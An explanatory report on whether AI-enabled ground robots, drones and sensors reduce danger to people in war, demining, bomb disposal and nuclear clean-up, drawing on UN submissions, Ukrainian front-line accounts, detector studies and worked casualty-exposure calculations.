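# Sending AI-enabled robots and sensors into danger instead of people: the benefits claimed and the safety objections

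## The claim, the machines and the terms

Armed forces and emergency services use robots and remote sensors for work that could easily kill a person, such as clearing mines, driving supplies along a road under fire, or searching a building that may collapse. Bomb-disposal teams have steered robots from behind cover for decades. Robots and sensors are now used on a larger scale, above all in Ukraine, and some of the machines and the software behind them use artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters claim that the machines lower the danger to people and give commanders and rescuers a faster and fuller picture of what is happening in the dangerous place.

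### What governments told the United Nations

Both claims appear in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78), a 2025 report by the United Nations Secretary-General. The General Assembly had asked states for their views on military AI, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that choose and attack targets on their own), and the report summarizes the replies received by 11 April 2025.

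According to paragraph 12, AI could make military work less risky for the people who do it. Machines might take over some hazardous jobs, such as clearing unexploded ordnance, or help rescuers search remote areas. Paragraphs 7, 8 and 13 cover the claim about situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. States saw speed as a chief advantage of AI, both in analysing information and in making decisions. They expected AI to increase situational awareness by working through large data sets and helping to detect threats. Some expected civilians to benefit too, since a force that understands where civilians are should make fewer mistakes.

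Two governments make the claim about danger more firmly in their own replies. The United Kingdom expects autonomous logistics and ordnance disposal to "reduce the need to have military personnel on the ground". The Netherlands states as fact that AI reduces risks for front-line personnel, but the reason it gives is a possibility, that AI-driven systems "may replace humans in certain activities".

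The same states listed dangers in paragraphs 15 to 21, and many of these are the benefits seen from the other side.

| Benefit claimed (paragraph) | Danger listed (paragraph) |
|---|---|
| Speed in analysis and decisions (7) | Less time for people to decide (16); miscalculation and unintended escalation (17) |
| Fewer errors than humans make (7, 13) | Target selection errors, biased data, poorly trained models (19) |
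| Reliability, safety and robustness (7) | Malfunction, design flaws, cyberattack, training data that an enemy has corrupted (19) |
| Support for human decisions (8) | Excessive trust in AI (16); automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (19) |
| Lower risk to military personnel (12) | A lower threshold for using force (17); more intense and lethal conflict for combatants (21) |
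| Better protection of civilians (8, 13) | Indiscriminate force, with unclear responsibility for it (21) |

Neither column is evidence. The United Nations summary records what states think AI could do, often attributing views only to "several States", and gives no test results, casualty figures or count of who agreed with what. States discussed the subject again in Geneva in June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants worried that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. They reached no consensus on rules, and the United States did not attend.

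Ukraine's reply is unusual, given that few states have as much experience of these machines in war. It acknowledges that AI can enhance military capabilities but lists only risks, including the hasty fitting of weapons with AI that identifies targets badly. Its government talks differently at home, where the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, described the country's ground robots as part of an approach "focused on protecting personnel" (quoted in Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). The two positions are compatible if the robots provide most of the protection and the AI provides little of it.

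### The machines

A ground robot, which military sources call a UGV (uncrewed or unmanned ground vehicle), usually moves on wheels or tracks. Ukraine's army has about 550 models from 270 domestic manufacturers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* puts the average price of a ground robot at about $30,000 and the load of a supply model at 200 to 600 kilograms, compared with roughly 20 for an infantryman over any significant distance. Besides resupply, Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) lists uses in reconnaissance, mine laying and clearance, evacuation of the wounded, deception, and attack with explosives or mounted weapons.

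Aerial drones range from cheap commercial aircraft with a camera to heavy bombers, which one Ukrainian corps has used to carry ground robots into the rear of Russian positions. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small aircraft, often carrying explosives, that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. Kirichenko writes that by late 2023 drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive any vehicle near the front, and that Ukrainian units began experimenting with ground robots in response. Much of the danger that ground robots now spare soldiers therefore comes from other uncrewed machines.

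Fixed sensors include cameras, microphones, radars and ground-vibration detectors. They can do the work of a sentry or a patrol, though a crew still has to go out to install and repair them. They are more useful on a shared network, and the Dutch reply to the United Nations describes "smart" sensors whose data many users can use at once.

Some systems are only software that sorts sensor data. France's Oreille d'or ("golden ear"), for example, is an acoustic system that goes through vast amounts of sound so that operators can concentrate on the signals that matter. The stakes are higher with the Maven Smart System, which Klare reports US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026.

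### Who decides, and over what connection

*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review of British policy, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how the human commands the machine, which decisions the human hands over, and how mature and reliable the machine is.

A robot carrying water and ammunition five kilometres to a trench can operate with different degrees of autonomy. Under remote operation, a soldier in a cellar watches the robot's video feed and steers the whole way. If the picture freezes, the soldier can no longer drive. With partial autonomy, the soldier marks points on a map and software steers between them, avoiding craters, while the soldier watches and takes over at a collapsed bridge. With full autonomy, the soldier gives a destination and a deadline, and the software picks the route, changes it when something blocks the way and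 determines whether to turn back.

Only the fully autonomous version would meet the UK Ministry of Defence definition that Krause uses. Under that definition, the system must be able to act on "high-level intent and direction" and choose among alternatives without depending on human oversight, although a human may still be watching. A machine that can operate without help relieves its operator, but if it also directs itself, an error in combat could be disastrous. If a capable machine has too little freedom, however, its owner loses much of what it could do.

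A separate set of terms describes the human's part in each decision. A human is *in the loop* when the machine needs approval for every action, *on the loop* when the machine acts unless the human interrupts, and *out of the loop* when the human can neither approve nor interrupt in time. A supervisor who watches ten supply robots and can stop any of them is nominally on the loop. But if one robot turns towards a minefield and the supervisor takes half a minute to notice, which is too long to stop it, the supervisor is out of the loop for that turn. The labels fit single decisions better than whole machines, since an armed robot may follow a moving figure with its camera unprompted and still need a person's approval to fire.

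Remote operation depends entirely on the control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the machine, and partial autonomy depends on it whenever the human has to step in. Jamming means flooding radio frequencies so that a control link or satellite navigation stops working. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, compares radio links with fibre-optic cables. An enemy can jam a radio link, and weather or terrain can interrupt it. Jamming does not affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits how far the robot can go from its operator, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Ryan reports that Ukraine's 3rd Corps set up radio beacons on the ground so that its drones could navigate and keep flying through heavy GPS jamming.

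A contested environment is one where an opponent actively tries to destroy, jam, deceive or capture the machine. A burning warehouse is dangerous but not contested, while a Ukrainian supply road is both. RAND describes the battlefield there as one where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line.

### What distance does and what AI adds

Most ground robots in use in 2026 are remotely operated, according to RAND in April. It added that their autonomous functions tend to serve specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, and that the robots do not yet drive themselves. This is a judgement, not a count, but other accounts fit it. Ryan points out that the vehicles still needed human operators when dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. In October 2026 TechRadar's *Ukraine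 is getting ground robots to carry out one of the riskiest* described a wheeled robot that unrolls wire obstacles across open ground while the engineers who steer it stay under cover. The article calls this machine both "remotely operated" and "autonomous", and readers can expect the same loose usage in other war reporting. It also puts recorded robot missions at 7,511 in January and 19,940 in July.

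The wire-laying robot protects its engineers by keeping them away from the danger, and AI plays no part in that. Exposure means the number of people in a dangerous place, the time they spend there and their chance of harm while there. It falls as soon as a cable or radio link lets people leave, by an amount that depends on where they go. TechRadar quotes a developer at the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid who describes operators in a safe zone 50 kilometres from the robot. An operator at the near end of a fibre-optic cable may well be inside RAND's 20-kilometre zone, safer than the soldier who once carried the wire but still in danger.

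DevDroid's armed robot, the Droid TW 12.7, combines distance with AI, and the two have separate effects. An operator drives it from a tablet, while AI software detects movement and enemy soldiers in the camera images at ranges of more than 2,000 feet (about 600 metres), according to BGR. BGR credits this model with fighting off Russian troops for 45 days. Ukrainian officials say that no soldier was at the position, though the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Without the software, the operator would be just as far away but might miss a man in the tree line. A soldier with the same software on a rifle sight would see more but would still be in the line of fire.

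AI can still add protection. If a robot can return by itself after losing its link to the operator, nobody has to walk out to fetch it. AI might also let one person look after several machines. RAND notes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, and in the 2017 plan that Krause cites, the US Army hoped for autonomy so that fewer soldiers would have to control robots.

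The risks divide in a similar way. Corrupted training data, unexplainable outputs and excessive trust in AI come with the software, so a plain remote-controlled cart has none of them. The cart's main weakness is jamming, which paragraphs 15 to 21 of the United Nations report don't mention, presumably because the states were answering a question about AI. But some dangers on the states' list can arise without AI. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London warns in TechRadar's article that any instrument for applying force from a distance may lower the threshold for using force.

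How much of a soldier's work a robot can take over depends heavily on the job. RAND's commentary, published shortly after Ukrainian robots had captured a Russian position, advised readers not to read too much into the event. Infantry can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops wheels and tracks. The control link is vulnerable. Driving autonomously across a battlefield would require a great deal of computing power, which either goes on board, making the robot more expensive and complex, or stays elsewhere, leaving the robot dependent on the link. These obstacles matter less in support roles such as resupply, casualty evacuation, combat engineering and mine clearance, where a robot is cheaper than a crewed vehicle and harder to spot. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, likewise says in BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Using Unmanned Ground Robots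 That Could Change Warfare* that Ukraine uses ground robots disproportionately for resupply.

The range of jobs has widened since April. In October, Ryan described a Ukrainian offensive in which ground robots breached obstacles and carried grenade launchers. But he presents them as working with infantry, and some of his detail comes from the attacking corps' own videos. According to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, Reuters also expects human troops to remain essential for many tasks, because the robots have limited mobility and their production is constrained.

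The term "safety case" has two nearly opposite meanings. In political argument, the safety case against a robot is the set of reasons for not using it, such as that an enemy may jam it, its supervisor may be too slow, or it may hit the wrong people. "Safety objections" is a clearer name for those. To an engineer, a safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The conclusion depends heavily on that use and environment. A sound safety case for a supply robot that crawls around a fenced training ground would prove nothing about the same robot on a road under jamming, or after a software update that lets it choose its own route.

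## How to measure the danger a robot removes

The three parts of exposure multiply, and their product is an expected number of casualties:

exposure = people × time × chance of harm per unit of time

Suppose three engineers work for two hours on a road where each has a 1% chance per hour of becoming a casualty. Their exposure is 3 × 2 × 0.01, or 0.06 expected casualties. If the danger depends more on the number of journeys than on the hours spent, the calculation can use journeys instead of hours.

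A robot removes this exposure for the people it replaces and creates some for others. Operators may sit within the enemy's range. Mechanics work near the front, recovery crews go out to fetch machines that have broken down, and a wounded soldier riding on a robot is in danger the whole way. What matters is the difference:

net benefit = exposure avoided − exposure created

Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, names "hours of human exposure avoided" as the main test of a ground robot, ahead of tons delivered or missions completed. Hours alone are a rough measure, because an hour in a cellar counts the same as an hour on a supply road, even if one is much more dangerous.

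### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit needs 100 supply runs. If soldiers make them, two go on each run, and each has a 2% chance per run of being hit. If robots make them, 20 machines get stuck, and two people go out to recover each one, each facing the same 2% risk. Each robot run also needs two operators, who each face a 0.1% risk because the enemy looks for them too.

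| Who is in danger | Calculation | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers carrying supplies (avoided) | 100 × 2 × 2% | 4.0 |
| Recovery crews (created) | 20 × 2 × 2% | 0.8 |
| Robot operators (created) | 100 × 2 × 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Net saving | 4.0 − 0.8 − 0.2 | 3.0 |

The robots prevent three casualties rather than four. Most of the difference comes from recovering stuck robots, because each recovery trip adds 0.04 expected casualties. With 95 trips, the net reduction would be zero. A commander who abandoned stuck robots would prevent 3.8 casualties but lose up to $600,000 worth of machines, at TechRadar's average price of about $30,000 each.

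In this example, we can also separate the benefit of distance from the benefit of AI. Plain remote control gives the saving of 3.0. Software that let half of the stuck robots return on their own would add 0.4, and letting one operator do the work of two would add another 0.1. On these numbers, AI is worth having but provides a small part of the protection.

Expected casualties are an average, and actual counts vary around it. A unit that expects four casualties could easily have two or seven, so one month with few casualties after the robots arrive is weak evidence that they reduced the danger. Measuring the benefit requires many runs, or separate estimates of each part of the formula.

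### Trips that nobody would have made

The figure of four casualties avoided assumes that soldiers would have made all 100 runs. A robot removes no danger by making a trip that nobody would have made on foot. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the robot, is usually the weakest part of a claim about lives saved.

If the commander would have sent soldiers on only the 40 most urgent runs and left the trench short of supplies, the robots avoid 1.6 casualties but still cause 1.0, for a net reduction of 0.6. If soldiers would have made only 25 runs, the robots don't reduce casualties at all. With fewer than 25, the robots increase the danger to the unit, though they keep the trench better supplied.

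Counting robot missions can also understate the danger removed. A supply robot carries at least ten times as much as an infantryman, so one robot run might replace five runs by two soldiers. The count therefore means little without information on how the supplies would otherwise have travelled, if at all.

Bidochko describes a case near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which the danger removed is hard to measure. Ukrainian commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a ground robot about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty. An FPV drone hit the robot, but the wounded soldier survived. The robot did not spare a driver, because no driver would have gone, but it may have spared a stretcher party if the commanders would otherwise have sent one. The wounded soldier benefited most clearly, since the ride was risky but staying was presumably riskier.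 Removing danger and making rescues possible are both real benefits, but a single count of "lives saved by robots" hides which one happened.

### Bomb disposal

In bomb disposal, the oldest of these uses, it is unusually clear what would have happened without the robot. *The Very First Bomb Disposal Robot* traces the machine to 1972, when Lieutenant-Colonel "Peter" Miller of the British Army took the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow and fitted it to carry a hook under a suspect car. Soldiers could then tow the car away, when an officer would otherwise have had to walk up to it. The Wheelbarrow, as the machine became known, had no AI. The army first used it in Northern Ireland.

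The number of lives the Wheelbarrow saved is much less clear. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* page says it is "believed" to have saved hundreds of civilian and military lives, but gives no calculation. Checking this would require knowing how many times a robot went forward, how often the bomb was real, and how likely a real bomb would have been to kill the officer approaching it. The civilian part of the claim is even harder to check, because a cordon protects bystanders whether a robot or an officer goes forward. The robot should therefore be credited only with preventing explosions that an officer would have failed to prevent.

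American bomb-disposal teams used tracked, remotely driven robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. Counting each wrecked robot there as one technician saved overstates what those robots prevented, because a technician without a robot might have destroyed the bomb from a distance or left it alone. The count also leaves out robots that came back in one piece, which may have spared someone the walk to a bomb.

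Newer equipment doesn't always reduce exposure further. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force tests backpack drones to accelerate bomb disposal missions* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which an American team compared a small drone with a tracked robot at a simulated casualty site. The drone was sending live video from the site before the robot had covered half the distance. But both machines let the team stay back, so the drone's speed could help the casualties most, and it makes the technicians safer only if they are waiting somewhere dangerous.

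### Mine clearance

People on the ground still do much of the work of clearing mines. Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) describes a dozen deminers sweeping metal detectors over land north-west of Kyiv. At another site, a man in a portable steel cage uses a joystick to drive a digger a few metres away as it churns up ground full of unexploded ordnance. The remote control and steel cage protect him without AI. He spends as long at the site as he would if he drove from the cab, but his chance of harm is lower.

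Drones let people survey mined land from a distance, and AI is meant to reduce the time experts spend examining the photographs. IEEE Spectrum's *Ukraine Is Riddled With Land Mines. Drones and AI Can Help* estimates that one square kilometre takes about 60,000 images and that an expert needs at least three minutes for each. That comes to at least about 3,000 hours per square kilometre.

Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* compares surveying drone images with and without AI. The humanitarian group Norwegian People's Aid ran two survey teams in the same region of Ukraine for six weeks in August and September 2025. One used SpotlightAI, a program that marks suspected explosives in drone images for a person to confirm or reject, and the other checked its images by eye. Each team spent about 325 person-hours and mapped two hazardous areas. The AI team's areas covered 39,072 square metres and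 the other team's covered 18,655, so the AI team mapped about twice as much hazardous land per person-hour.

This is weak evidence that the software doubles output. The AI team surveyed four villages and the other team surveyed eleven different ones, so a single large minefield could account for the gap. The AI team also flew its drone for twice as long. More encouragingly, both teams still spent about 45 person-hours processing images, according to their time sheets. Htut treats the larger share of land marked hazardous as a sign of accuracy, but the study has no count of missed mines or false alarms, and he warns that the study doesn't establish cause.

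The earlier publicity claimed much larger benefits than Htut's six-week comparison, which found no gain in speed. In November 2025 Safe Pro Group, which sells SpotlightAI, and Norwegian People's Aid announced preliminary results that included a productivity gain of more than 800%. Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) also reported that surveys were 300% faster.

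The software also did not take anyone out of a minefield. This kind of survey is "non-intrusive", meaning that teams interview residents and look from outside, with or without AI. Any reduction in exposure comes later, if the survey produces a tighter boundary and clearance crews search less land. Much of the land they skip, however, was never very dangerous because it has no mines. Civilians may gain more, because they live beside the minefield until somebody clears it. After a serviceman stepped on a mine while gathering firewood, the HALO Trust, a demining charity, started work at the site that Reuters visited.

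#### How many mines the software finds

A detector's *recall* is the share of real mines it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its alarms that are real. A false alarm sends a deminer to inspect a stone or a tin can, while a miss leaves a mine unmarked.

*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint, reports that ordinary colour images from drones revealed 94.8% of the ordnance lying on the surface of a test minefield, but only 45.4% of the targets were distinctive enough to identify uniquely. Ground-penetrating radar found 18.2% of the buried plastic mines from a drone and 55.6% from a cart. Baur, in *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, describes the test field, which holds 143 items on a range in Oklahoma, and concludes that the traditional handheld metal detector is still the most effective tool for buried targets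 overall, which means that someone still has to walk the ground to find them.

Image detectors find far fewer mines when the landscape differs from the one they were trained on. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of image detectors on pictures of replica mines in Italy. The detectors' recall, the share of mines they found, was 70% to 85% on other Italian pictures. On pictures from the United States, 31 of the 35 found fewer than half of the mines. The best had a recall of 67.5% and a precision of 88.3%, so for every 100 mines in the pictures it would find about 68, miss 32 and raise nine false alarms. A real survey might do somewhat better, since a drone often photographs the same spot several times, but a mine under a bush can be hard to see in every picture.

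Karwandyar et al., at Binghamton University, found a steeper drop when they tested their detector on a separately collected set of images of the PFM-1, a small plastic mine scattered from aircraft. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, reports that one model's recall fell from 93% to 24% while its precision rose from 57% to 74%. A second model's recall fell from 85% to 14% and its precision from 94% to 80%. Most of the alarms on the new images were real, so a user who checked only the alarms would have thought either model was working well.

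Field trials have been harder to interpret. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) reports on seven teams that searched for 33 real munitions that contained no explosives. The best two teams found just over 55%. Scrap metal on the range made the false-alarm count unreliable, and the organisers had laid the items only a day earlier, so freshly dug soil probably made some of them easier to find. HALO told Reuters that its AI had reached "around 70% accuracy", which could mean recall, precision or something else. The UK government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* announces a successful army trial in 2026 with dozens of replica mines, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

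False alarms are probably a smaller worry than missed mines. Metal detectors already produce around 100 false alarms for each real target, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), and deminers cope with them. An operator can make the software more sensitive so that it misses fewer mines but raises more false alarms, which is often a good trade in demining.

How much a miss matters depends on what people do with the map. If deminers search the whole area anyway, a missed mine matters little. If officials use a clean map to declare land safe, a farmer may later step on the mine. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, Gasser (2024) asks enthusiasts, "Would you walk on land declared safe by an unproven technology"? For the detector with a recall of 67.5%, the sensible answer is no, but it could still be very useful for deciding where to send deminers first.

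### Nuclear clean-up

Radiation is the one danger here that people can measure almost exactly. A badge records each worker's dose, which is the strength of the radiation multiplied by the time spent in it. Adding up everyone's doses gives the *collective dose*, in person-sieverts (the sievert is the unit of radiation dose to the body). Radiation protection specialists normally assume that the chance of harm rises in proportion to the dose.

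A proper test of how much radiation exposure a robot prevents compares the dose workers receive when the same task is done with and without the robot. A total for a whole site can't show this, because it combines the doses of thousands of people doing every kind of job. For example, 8,162 people worked in November 2025 at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese power station where reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. They received an average of 0.21 millisieverts each, according to *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Multiplying these figures gives a collective dose of about 1.7 person-sieverts for the month, but not the amount of exposure that robots prevented.

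This comparison again uses invented numbers. Four workers each spend 15 minutes inspecting a pipe where the radiation dose rate is 20 millisieverts an hour, so their collective dose is 20 person-millisieverts. If a robot does the inspection, three workers spend an hour setting it up where the rate is 1 millisievert an hour, and their collective dose is 3 person-millisieverts. The robot therefore reduces the collective dose by 17 person-millisieverts. If it jams and two people spend 15 minutes freeing it near the pipe, they receive another 10, and the reduction falls to 7.

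This comparison doesn't fit the work of the best-known robots at Fukushima. About 880 tonnes of hazardous material remain inside the plant, including melted fuel in places where the radiation is far too strong for people, according to AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), planned to start removing it in late 2021, according to The Star's *A robot will soon try to remove melted nuclear fuel* (2024). A telescopic device brought out about 0.693 grams in November 2024 and 0.187 grams in April 2025, together about a billionth of the total, according to Japan's industry ministry (METI, 2025).

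Several robots failed. One stalled inside Unit 1 in 2015 and another jammed in Unit 2 in 2017, and TEPCO left both behind. Radiation also damages electronics, and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, wants retrieval equipment to have circuits that withstand it better. The Independent reports that problems with the order of the pipes and with a camera delayed the first retrieval by several months, and that workers then trained intensively to avoid a repeat.

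Nobody would have walked in to pick up the fuel, so these robots avoided no radiation dose, but the people who prepared and serviced them did receive some. The retrievals so far have therefore increased workers' total exposure. The reason to accept that exposure is that the retrievals may lead to the removal of material that would otherwise stay dangerous for a very long time.

The next machine, a robot arm 22 metres long and weighing 4.6 tonnes, is much bigger than the telescopic device and can reach a wider area. IRID (2026), the research institute that has worked on the arm since 2017, handed it over in April 2026. A third retrieval is planned for autumn 2026 (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Unveils New Robot Arm for Nuclear Debris Removal*, 2026). Workers have to install and maintain the arm, so the radiation dose they receive for each gram retrieved would be a fair way to compare the two machines.

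### Where the argument is strongest

The argument for sending a machine is strongest when the task has a clear end and few surprises, a stopped robot harms nobody, and no opponent interferes. Moving one car or inspecting one pipe meets the first condition. A remotely driven digger that stops in a minefield meets the second, because the mines stay where they are and the crew can take its time. Nuclear clean-up meets all three fairly well, although a robot that jams in a narrow passage can block the next one.

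AI detectors meet the second condition less well than they appear to, because their failures are harder to notice than a digger's breakdown. A detector that fails on unfamiliar soil still produces a map, but the map shows fewer hazards than are there.

Bomb disposal is weaker on the third, since a bomb-maker who expects a robot can plan for it. A surrounding war can affect even humanitarian demining. In the trial that Crowther and Shepel describe, flight bans interrupted the work, once for a whole day, and the teams saw signs of degraded satellite navigation.

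A supply road under fire fails the third condition completely, because the chance of harm there doesn't stay fixed. If robots start delivering most of the supplies, the enemy has good reason to target their operators. In the invented example, raising the operators' risk from 0.1% to 1% per run would raise their expected casualties from 0.2 to 2.0 and reduce the net saving from 3.0 to 1.2.

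## Ground robots at the Ukrainian front: what they have taken over from soldiers

### The last kilometres

Supplies for a Ukrainian trench leave the rear on a large truck, which stops well short of the front. Crews move the load to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and soldiers carry it the rest of the way on foot. Bidochko points out that every transfer reduces the amount that can go forward and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect.

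Drones have made the final stretch to frontline positions longer and much deadlier. FPV pilots search the roads from the air, other drones wait on the ground for targets, and Russian forces scatter mines from a distance. This strip along the front is known as the kill zone. According to NATO documents cited in Glavcom's *Чи врятує робот пораненого?* (2026), a strike there can come within minutes of detection. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Units that spread out and dig in to survive also need more batteries, building material and electronic equipment.

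In Radio Svoboda's *Дрони рятують життя солдатів. Історії евакуації поранених з допомогою НРК*, an ambulance crew from Ukraine's 128th Heavy Mechanised Brigade describes how ground robots affect evacuation. The crew drives an armoured vehicle and may wait half a day or longer for a clear sky. On one rescue, a damaged wheel ended the first attempt, and mines blew three wheels off the vehicle on the second. On the third, a neighbouring unit's ground robot carried two wounded soldiers about three kilometres over the same ground to the ambulance.

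### A supply run

Units modify nearly every robot model before using it, according to a technology liaison with the Azov Corps quoted in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. They often have to add cameras and a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service that commonly carries the control link. Someone also has to plan the robot's route. Andrei Kushniarou of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told the same outlet that he had seen operators use one supply route for half a year, which makes the robots easy to ambush.

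Soldiers load the robot and an operator drives it by video. Routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone, and the robots typically travel at 15 kilometres an hour at most, so a mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. If the video link breaks, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

The 128th Brigade's robots usually carry fuel, ammunition, batteries and food to drone crews, who fly the parcels on to the dugouts. The robots replace drivers and carriers on the middle part of the journey, but loaders, operators, mechanics and drone crews still have to be within reach of them. The brigade's robot section averages about two runs on a working night and can manage four.

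The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, known as Lava, uses ground robots for up to 90% of its deliveries. Bidochko reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. At 20 kilograms per soldier, 300 tons would be about 15,000 loads. Soldiers would never have carried all of that by hand, so much of the increase must have replaced vehicle deliveries or brought supplies that the trenches would otherwise have gone without.

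Lava has also tested having software drive. A robot with a laser scanner drove the route and built a three-dimensional model of it. A second robot then followed the model, using cameras to recognise the road and obstacles. The corps says in Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* that the second robot covered 93% of the 20-kilometre route without its operator, who drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* says the robot covered nearly the whole distance "without operator intervention", which is a slight overstatement.

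Remote operation already kept the driver out of the kill zone on that trip, so the AI didn't remove anyone from it. The AI lets the operator watch for mines and drones instead of steering, and it makes the robot less dependent on a continuous link. The battalion's commander wants one dispatcher to eventually handle several robots. But the scanning robot has to cross the same ground first, and its model goes out of date if a bomb later craters the road.

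### Evacuating a wounded soldier

Before sending a robot to evacuate a wounded soldier, its operators ask how badly the soldier is hurt, because they need to drive slowly if the injury is severe. A robot commander in the National Guard's Khartiia brigade explains in 24 Kanal's *Росіяни постійно полюють, роблять засідки* that the team communicates through a drone and keeps checking the casualty's condition. A specialist plans a route that includes places where the robot can shelter. A medic stays in contact with the wounded soldier and helps prepare for loading, and engineers stand by in case the robot gets stuck.

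Someone at the position then has to load the casualty onto the robot. In the 128th Brigade's rescue, the less badly wounded soldier helped the other. The brigade now practises loading with recruits, partly because frightened soldiers had been breaking the robots' antennas.

The robot carries the wounded soldier across the most dangerous ground to a meeting point, where medics in an armoured vehicle take over. They treat the soldier on the way to a stabilisation point, a medical post near the front. The robot often picks up the wounded on its way back from delivering supplies. Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command says in Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* that a wounded soldier may wait several days for such a trip.

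A wounded soldier evacuated by robot gets no treatment during the ride. If a tourniquet stays high on the thigh for hours, the soldier can lose the whole leg, and a robot can't loosen or move it. In LB.ua's *Вивезти пораненого з кілзони* (2026), Ihor Lutsenko, a soldier and former member of parliament, says the robots usually average no more than 7 to 10 kilometres an hour. Delays can matter more than speed. The robot evacuation near Pokrovsk in March covered about 24 kilometres in all and took more than 12 hours.

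The design of evacuation robots also involves a trade-off between protection and ease of escape. The Maul, which can reach 60 kilometres an hour, carries the casualty in a closed capsule that stops shrapnel, but the soldier inside would struggle to get out after a breakdown. On the tracked Termit, which reaches 15 kilometres an hour, the soldier lies in an open cradle under a ballistic blanket and can escape more easily. Plis notes that most casualties ride in the open and sometimes have to shoot at drones themselves.

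Lutsenko says today's ground robots are suited to recovering bodies, and that units use them for the wounded out of desperation. He favours armoured vehicles, and the Glavcom article that quotes him promotes a Ukrainian armoured ambulance. But the Medical Forces partly agree with him. Their deputy commander, Serhii Tolkachov, says in Glavcom's *Евакуація поранених* that crewed armoured ambulances take priority when the risk is acceptable, because medics can treat patients on the way. A robot makes most sense when sending a crew would probably lead to more casualties.

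#### Fifteen drones and seven robots

In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a Ukrainian medical company, describes an early operation that used about four robots to bring out one wounded soldier. On another mission, a robot crossing open ground came under attack from about 15 FPV drones as well as artillery. A crewed vehicle would have exposed medics to the same fire, and its size and heat would have made it easier to find. But a wounded soldier riding on the robot is still exposed to any attack on it.

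In the second case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots that his comrades sent for him. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. At the average price of about $30,000, the six lost robots would have cost around $180,000. Bidochko considers this loss justified compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams through the same terrain.

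That comparison probably overstates the danger removed, because few commanders would have sent a seventh team after losing six. A commander might have sent one or two and then stopped, or sent nobody. The robots' clearest achievement was to let the unit keep trying, so the soldier got six more chances than a cautious commander would have given him by sending people.

### What the monthly totals count

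The number of missions rose quickly in 2026. These are the Defence Ministry's figures, as news organisations and officials reported them:

| Month in 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| March | more than 9,000 | more than 290 |
| May | about 14,000 | about 450 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The October figure, from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, is an average of one completed mission every 85 seconds.

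Much of the early growth in missions came from more units using ground robots. The number of these units rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, while the average number of missions per unit fell slightly, from about 64 to about 61. Experienced units may still have run more missions in May than in January, with new units bringing the average down.

Most of these missions carry supplies. The ministry's published total doesn't separate logistics from evacuation. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat. Evacuation seems to be a small part of that 95%. A robot company in the 110th Mechanised Brigade told Radio Svoboda that it had completed about 60 medical evacuations and hundreds of supply runs.

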